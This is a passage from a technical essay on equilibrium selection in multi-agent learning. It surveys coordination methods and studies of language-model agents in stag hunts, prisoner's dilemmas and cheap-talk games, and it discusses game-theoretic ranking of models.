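Researchers measure how far separate runs disagree by pairing agents that did not train together. Suppose four of ten runs end at (Stag, Stag) and six at (Hare, Hare). Agents paired with their own training partners average 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. There are 90 ways to pair a Row agent from one run with a Column agent from another. In 12 of them both hunt stag, in 30 both hunt hare, and in 48 they choose differently, which gives one agent 3 and the other nothing. The average payoff across the 90 pairings is 2.0. The gap of 0.8 is the payoff lost because the runs learned incompatible conventions. A gap of zero does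 not mean the agents play well, since ten runs that all end at (Hare, Hare) would score 2 on both measures.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method to close this gap in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Agents from different runs have probably settled on different levers, so when paired they earn only 1/9 on average. In other-play, each agent trains with a partner whose interchangeable options have been randomly relabelled. Choosing a lever that pays 1 then earns 1/9 on average, while choosing the tenth earns 0.9, so every run learns to choose the tenth.

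Other-play helps when a game has symmetries that the designer knows. It changes nothing in the stag hunt, because the two actions have different payoffs and so cannot be swapped by relabelling. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains an agent with a single partner on a huge variety of computer-generated tasks, rather than with many partners on one task. Conventions that work in only one task are of little use, so the agent has to learn more general ways to cooperate. In tests with human partners, these agents outperformed those trained with competing methods.

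### Does random exploration lead to perfect equilibria?

Agents commonly explore by taking a random action in a small share of rounds, however much they have already learned. Garrido-Merchán compares this with Selten's trembles and concludes that such an agent implicitly aims at a perfect equilibrium. In the supporting example, both players get 0 if Row plays *a* and Column plays *d*, and 1 otherwise. If Column plays *d* one time in a hundred, *a* earns Row 0.99 on average and the alternative earns 1, so Row learns to avoid *a*.

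The claim also holds in Game 1 if exploration never stops. If each agent takes the unintended action in 5 percent of rounds and estimates payoffs accurately, the agents leave (Down, Right) and settle at (Up, Left). Each agent's average payoff falls from 1.90 to 1.00.

Most training schedules reduce exploration over time, which can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose each agent tracks the average payoff of each of its actions. Row has played Down 990 times, and Column explored Left in 10 of those rounds, so Down's average is 1.98. Row has tried Up only ten times, and Column happened to play Left in one of them, so Up's average is 1.90. Since Column plays Left about 1 percent of the time, Up's expected payoff is 1.99. If both agents keep exploring, Up's average will rise towards 1.99 and Row will switch to Up, but if exploration stops now, Row will keep playing Down forever.

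In Selten's definition, players respond correctly to every mistake, however rare. A learning agent relies on estimates to choose its responses, and the rarer the mistakes are, the less it learns about how to respond to them. An agent whose exploration fades quickly can therefore end at an equilibrium that is not perfect.

Garrido-Merchán also links Boltzmann exploration to Myerson's proper equilibrium. An agent using this method follows the logit rule, which makes worse mistakes rarer, but not always as rare as properness requires. In one game, playing Right always lowers Column's payoff by 1, and Top is better for Row than Bottom only if Column plays Right. At a precision of 5, Column plays Right 0.7 percent of the time. Top is then better by only 0.007, and Row plays it 50.8 percent of the time. As precision rises, Column's mistakes vanish so quickly that Row ends up choosing Top and Bottom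 equally often. Bottom is weakly dominated, so this result is not even a perfect equilibrium. Uniform exploration at a constant rate does better here, because Column keeps playing Right often enough for Row to learn that Top is better.

Garrido-Merchán, in a summary table, rates the link between perfection and training as a structural analogy, the weakest of three grades. That rating fits these examples better than the claim that exploring agents aim at perfect equilibria.

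### Training for the best equilibrium

Exploration does not help agents reach the better equilibrium of the stag hunt. Hare is the better action against a partner who still acts at random, so an ordinary learner moves towards it. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2023) presents a method to prevent this in games without conflict, where all players agree on which outcome is best.

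In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates the payoff of each action, and an actor shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. In Pareto Actor-Critic, the critic estimates payoffs for combinations of all the agents' actions. Each actor then evaluates its own actions assuming that the other agents will do whatever is best for it. Under this assumption, Stag is worth 4 and Hare 3 in the stag hunt, so both agents move towards Stag from any starting point.

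In a game without conflict, the optimistic assumption is self-fulfilling, because the other agents want the same outcome and are training in the same way. In other games it can mislead them. In the battle of the sexes, each player would assume that the other will give way, and they would end up in different places. The method also doesn't help in Game 1, even though both players like (Down, Right) best. If Column plays Right, Row gets 2 from either action, so the optimistic estimate gives Row no reason to prefer Down.

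The method also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar partners. In the lever game it leaves the nine best levers tied, so separate runs can still choose different ones. In the stag hunt, a trained agent earns nothing if its new partner hunts hare. The method makes optimistic assumptions about how partners will behave during training, and it does not protect against partners who behave otherwise.

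Later work, notably *Optimism as risk-seeking in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), connects optimism with attitudes to risk. This fits the evolutionary model in which hunters who like risk settle on hunting stag. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that optimistic methods are good at finding cooperation but tend to lose it when partners behave erratically.

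### Risk-averse quantal response training

Learning agents have to estimate payoffs, and small errors in the estimates can change which equilibrium they select. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose the first action, *α* each if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both select the first action if *α* is 0.99 and the second if it is 1.01, so a tiny error in estimating *α* can switch an agent's whole strategy.

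They train agents to play a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium instead. Each player chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes

−(1/*τ*) log E[exp(−*τu*)] + (1/*λ*) × entropy.

Here *u* is the player's payoff, averaged over the player's own randomization but not over the partner's actions, and E averages over the partner's actions. *τ* measures risk aversion, and entropy measures how evenly the player spreads probability over the available actions. As *τ* approaches 0, the equilibrium becomes the ordinary logit quantal response equilibrium with precision *λ*. With enough risk aversion and randomness, the equilibrium is unique, and an error in the estimated payoffs changes the players' strategies by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the error.

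For games with several steps, the training algorithm repeats the following procedure:

1. Starting from the last step, estimate from past play what each combination of actions will pay each agent, and add a bonus for combinations that the agents have rarely tried.
2. Compute the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium of the resulting payoff table.
3. Use the agents' values at that equilibrium to estimate payoffs one step earlier, and work back to the beginning.
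4. Play the game once with these strategies and add the results to the data.

On coordination benchmarks, agents trained this way did about as well with their training partners as agents trained to play Nash equilibria, and they were substantially more robust with partners from other training runs.

This stability can lower the players' payoffs. For example, when *α* is exactly 1, the two actions are interchangeable, so a unique equilibrium must give them equal probability. The players then match only half the time and get 0.5 each, although either convention would give them 1.

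In the stag hunt, risk aversion removes the better equilibrium. A risk-averse hunter acts as though the partner's odds of hunting stag were lower than they are. If *τ* is 0.5 and both hunters choose Stag 98 percent of the time, each treats the other's odds of 49 to 1 as about 7 to 1. At a precision of 4, this removes the quantal response equilibrium with 98 percent Stag. In the only remaining equilibrium, the hunters choose Stag about 3 times in 10,000. Unfamiliar partners will then coordinate reliably on Hare, the worse outcome.

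### Keeping cooperation going with erratic partners

Ganguly and colleagues show that an agent that is risk-averse about its rewards needs more confidence in its partner before it hunts stag, because Stag's payoff depends on the partner and Hare's is certain. They argue that the agent should instead be cautious about how much it learns from a partner it cannot predict.

Their agent keeps a running estimate *q* of how often its partner hunts stag. When the agent has hunted stag, it multiplies the resulting update by

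1 / (1 + *βq*(1 − *q*)).

Updates after hunting hare stay at full size, while updates after hunting stag are multiplied by a factor, which is 0.83 when *β* = 1 and *q* = 0.7. The agent therefore reacts less strongly to a bad result from hunting stag when it is unsure what its partner will do.

The effect depends on the agent's recent payoffs, because the algorithm judges each result against their average. In one of the paper's examples, hunting stag together yields 5, hunting it alone yields −5, and a hare always yields 2. An ordinary learner moves towards Stag only if the partner hunts stag more than 70 percent of the time. With a factor of 0.83, an agent that has been averaging 4 keeps moving towards Stag if the partner hunts stag at least about 66 percent of the time, while an agent that has been averaging 0 needs about 74 percent. The rule therefore helps sustain cooperation that is already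 successful but makes it harder to start. The paper's general formula gives a threshold of about 68 percent for this game, though the accompanying table lists 58.

In the main experiment, the partner's strategy changed at random at every step. An agent trained with a standard algorithm hunted stag about 63 percent of the time. With *β* = 1, the agent kept cooperating, and in further tests with noisy partners it hunted stag more than 92 percent of the time. With *β* = −1, which amplifies the updates after hunting stag, it hunted stag about 10 percent of the time.

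These results provide weaker support than they seem to. The paper describes *β* = 1 as risk-seeking in this experiment but as risk-averse in another, where agents with that setting fell to about 50 percent cooperation under heavy noise. Hunting stag at a high rate is also not always a success. A partner whose strategy is drawn symmetrically at random hunts stag half the time on average. With payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, hunting stag with such a partner has an expected payoff of 0, while hunting hare has a payoff of 2.

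### Language models in the stag hunt

Language models learn mostly from text and may never have trained on a particular game, yet companies increasingly use them as agents that deal with other agents. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, usually for ten rounds. One was the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, in which a player should hunt stag only if at least about 67 percent sure that the partner will too. A riskier version, with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, raises that threshold to 75 percent.

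Affonso reports how often players matched across six coordination games combined, but not how often each model hunted stag. The matching rate ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across models. Affonso concludes that models from different developers coordinate similarly, but this is little evidence of which equilibrium they choose, because two models that always hunt hare match as often as two that always hunt stag. The nine frontier models also played only against scripted opponents, so their scores measure how well they adapted to a fixed pattern.

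The models differed much more in ten games in which individual and group interests conflict, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games:

| Model | Average cooperation | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
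| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Backward induction starts from the last round and predicts defection in every round of a prisoner's dilemma that has a known end. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 defected in the last round but did not extend the argument to the earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 did not defect even in the last round.

The four larger Claude models each cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time. Google's Flash models became more cooperative over successive generations, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. The larger models faced different opponents and played each game only once per opponent, so comparisons between large and small models are less reliable than those among the small ones.

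*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested four different models in a four-player game where hunting stag succeeds only if everyone does it. The models hunted stag 0 percent of the time without messages and 96.7 percent of the time when each could first announce one word.

Groups made up of two pairs from the same model families hunted stag 52.2 percent of the time without messages and every time with them. Models from one family may have learned similar expectations in training, much as agents from one training run share a convention. The increase with messages resembles what Cooper and colleagues found with human players, who also had no reason to lie if they planned to hunt hare.

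Experience with other games also affected how models behaved. Madmoun and Lahlou had models play a sequence of games, most of which reward defection, and gave them written lessons drawn from each one. In a later public goods game with punishment, these models earned 27 percent less than untrained models. Some argued that cooperation was bound to fail, as it had before. Models given neutral advice instead of the lessons earned more than the untrained models, so the lower earnings came from the lessons rather than the games themselves.

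### When messages are false

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same kind of four-player game with one player who always announced stag and then hunted hare. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag. A player who hunts hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag without everyone else gets nothing. Because the deceptive player never hunts stag, the others' best response once they notice the deception is to hunt hare.

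Honest players chose Stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, 43 percent in the second and still 38 percent in the last. The models split into two types. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to Hare after the first betrayal in every trial, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept choosing Stag. The first type earned 2.42 per round and the second 0.45. The types are not entirely fixed, since GPT-4o always switched permanently in some groups of four but did so in fewer than half the trials in groups of five or six.

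El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each model could see, with no deceiver present. In one arrangement, each player saw only the messages of two neighbours. All four models hunted stag in 5 percent of rounds when they knew about the restriction, and in every round when they did not. El Mir and colleagues suggest that knowing about hidden messages makes models doubt the players whose messages they cannot see. But the prompt that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players. Even when every message was visible, that change in the prompt raised success from 70 to 100 percent, so the wording accounts for part of the difference.

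Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, corrupted actions as well as messages. Groups of identical models spoke in turn, and a program reversed some players' choices before anyone else saw them. The reversed choices also determined the payoffs. The payoff was 4 for a successful stag hunt and always 2 for hunting hare. In the main setting, the stag hunt succeeded only if three of the five players joined it.

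| Players whose choices the program reversed | Success according to original choices | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 77.8% | 12.3% |

Most of the collapse came directly from the program's reversals. If all five choose Stag and the program reverses four of the choices, only one stag hunter remains. The models' own choices changed much less, which the threshold helps to explain. If the others choose independently, hunting stag is worthwhile when each of them is at least about 39 percent likely to do so, compared with 84 percent if all five were needed. The figure is 67 percent in El Mir and colleagues' game, where one defector ruins the hunt, so persistence there is harder to justify.

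### Rating models with an equilibrium

Equilibrium selection also matters when researchers rank language models. They usually have people compare two models' answers, then compute ratings from the results. Those ratings depend on which prompts people submit and which models take part. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses prompts and two others choose models. An equilibrium of this game determines which prompts and rival models count most, and a model's rating is how well it does against them.

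If there are several equilibria, they can produce different rankings. Suppose one player picks a topic, another picks a model, and both receive the model's lead over its rival on that topic:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Essays | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

At (Coding, A), model A rates 3 and model B rates 0. At (Essays, B), A rates 0 and B rates 2, and at the mixed equilibrium both rate 1.2. An evaluator who ran a solver from a random starting point might report any of these rankings.

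The 2025 work dealt with this by starting from random play and following the quantal response curve as precision rises. In the small game, Coding and model A are each worth 1.5 against random play, and the alternatives are worth 1, so the curve leads to (Coding, A), which is also risk-dominant. The actual rating game had at least 128 mixed equilibria, and the equilibrium at the end of the curve was the least risky. Evaluators who follow the same curve get the same ranking, but the ranking still depends on the convention of using that curve.

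Unless the method corrects for it, adding copies of a model can also change the ranking. If ten identical copies of model B enter the small game, random play picks a copy of B ten times in eleven. Essays then look like the better topic, and the curve leads to the equilibrium that ranks B first. Harsanyi and Selten's theory has a similar weakness. The 2025 method avoids this problem by changing how it measures randomness, so that adding copies does not affect the ratings.
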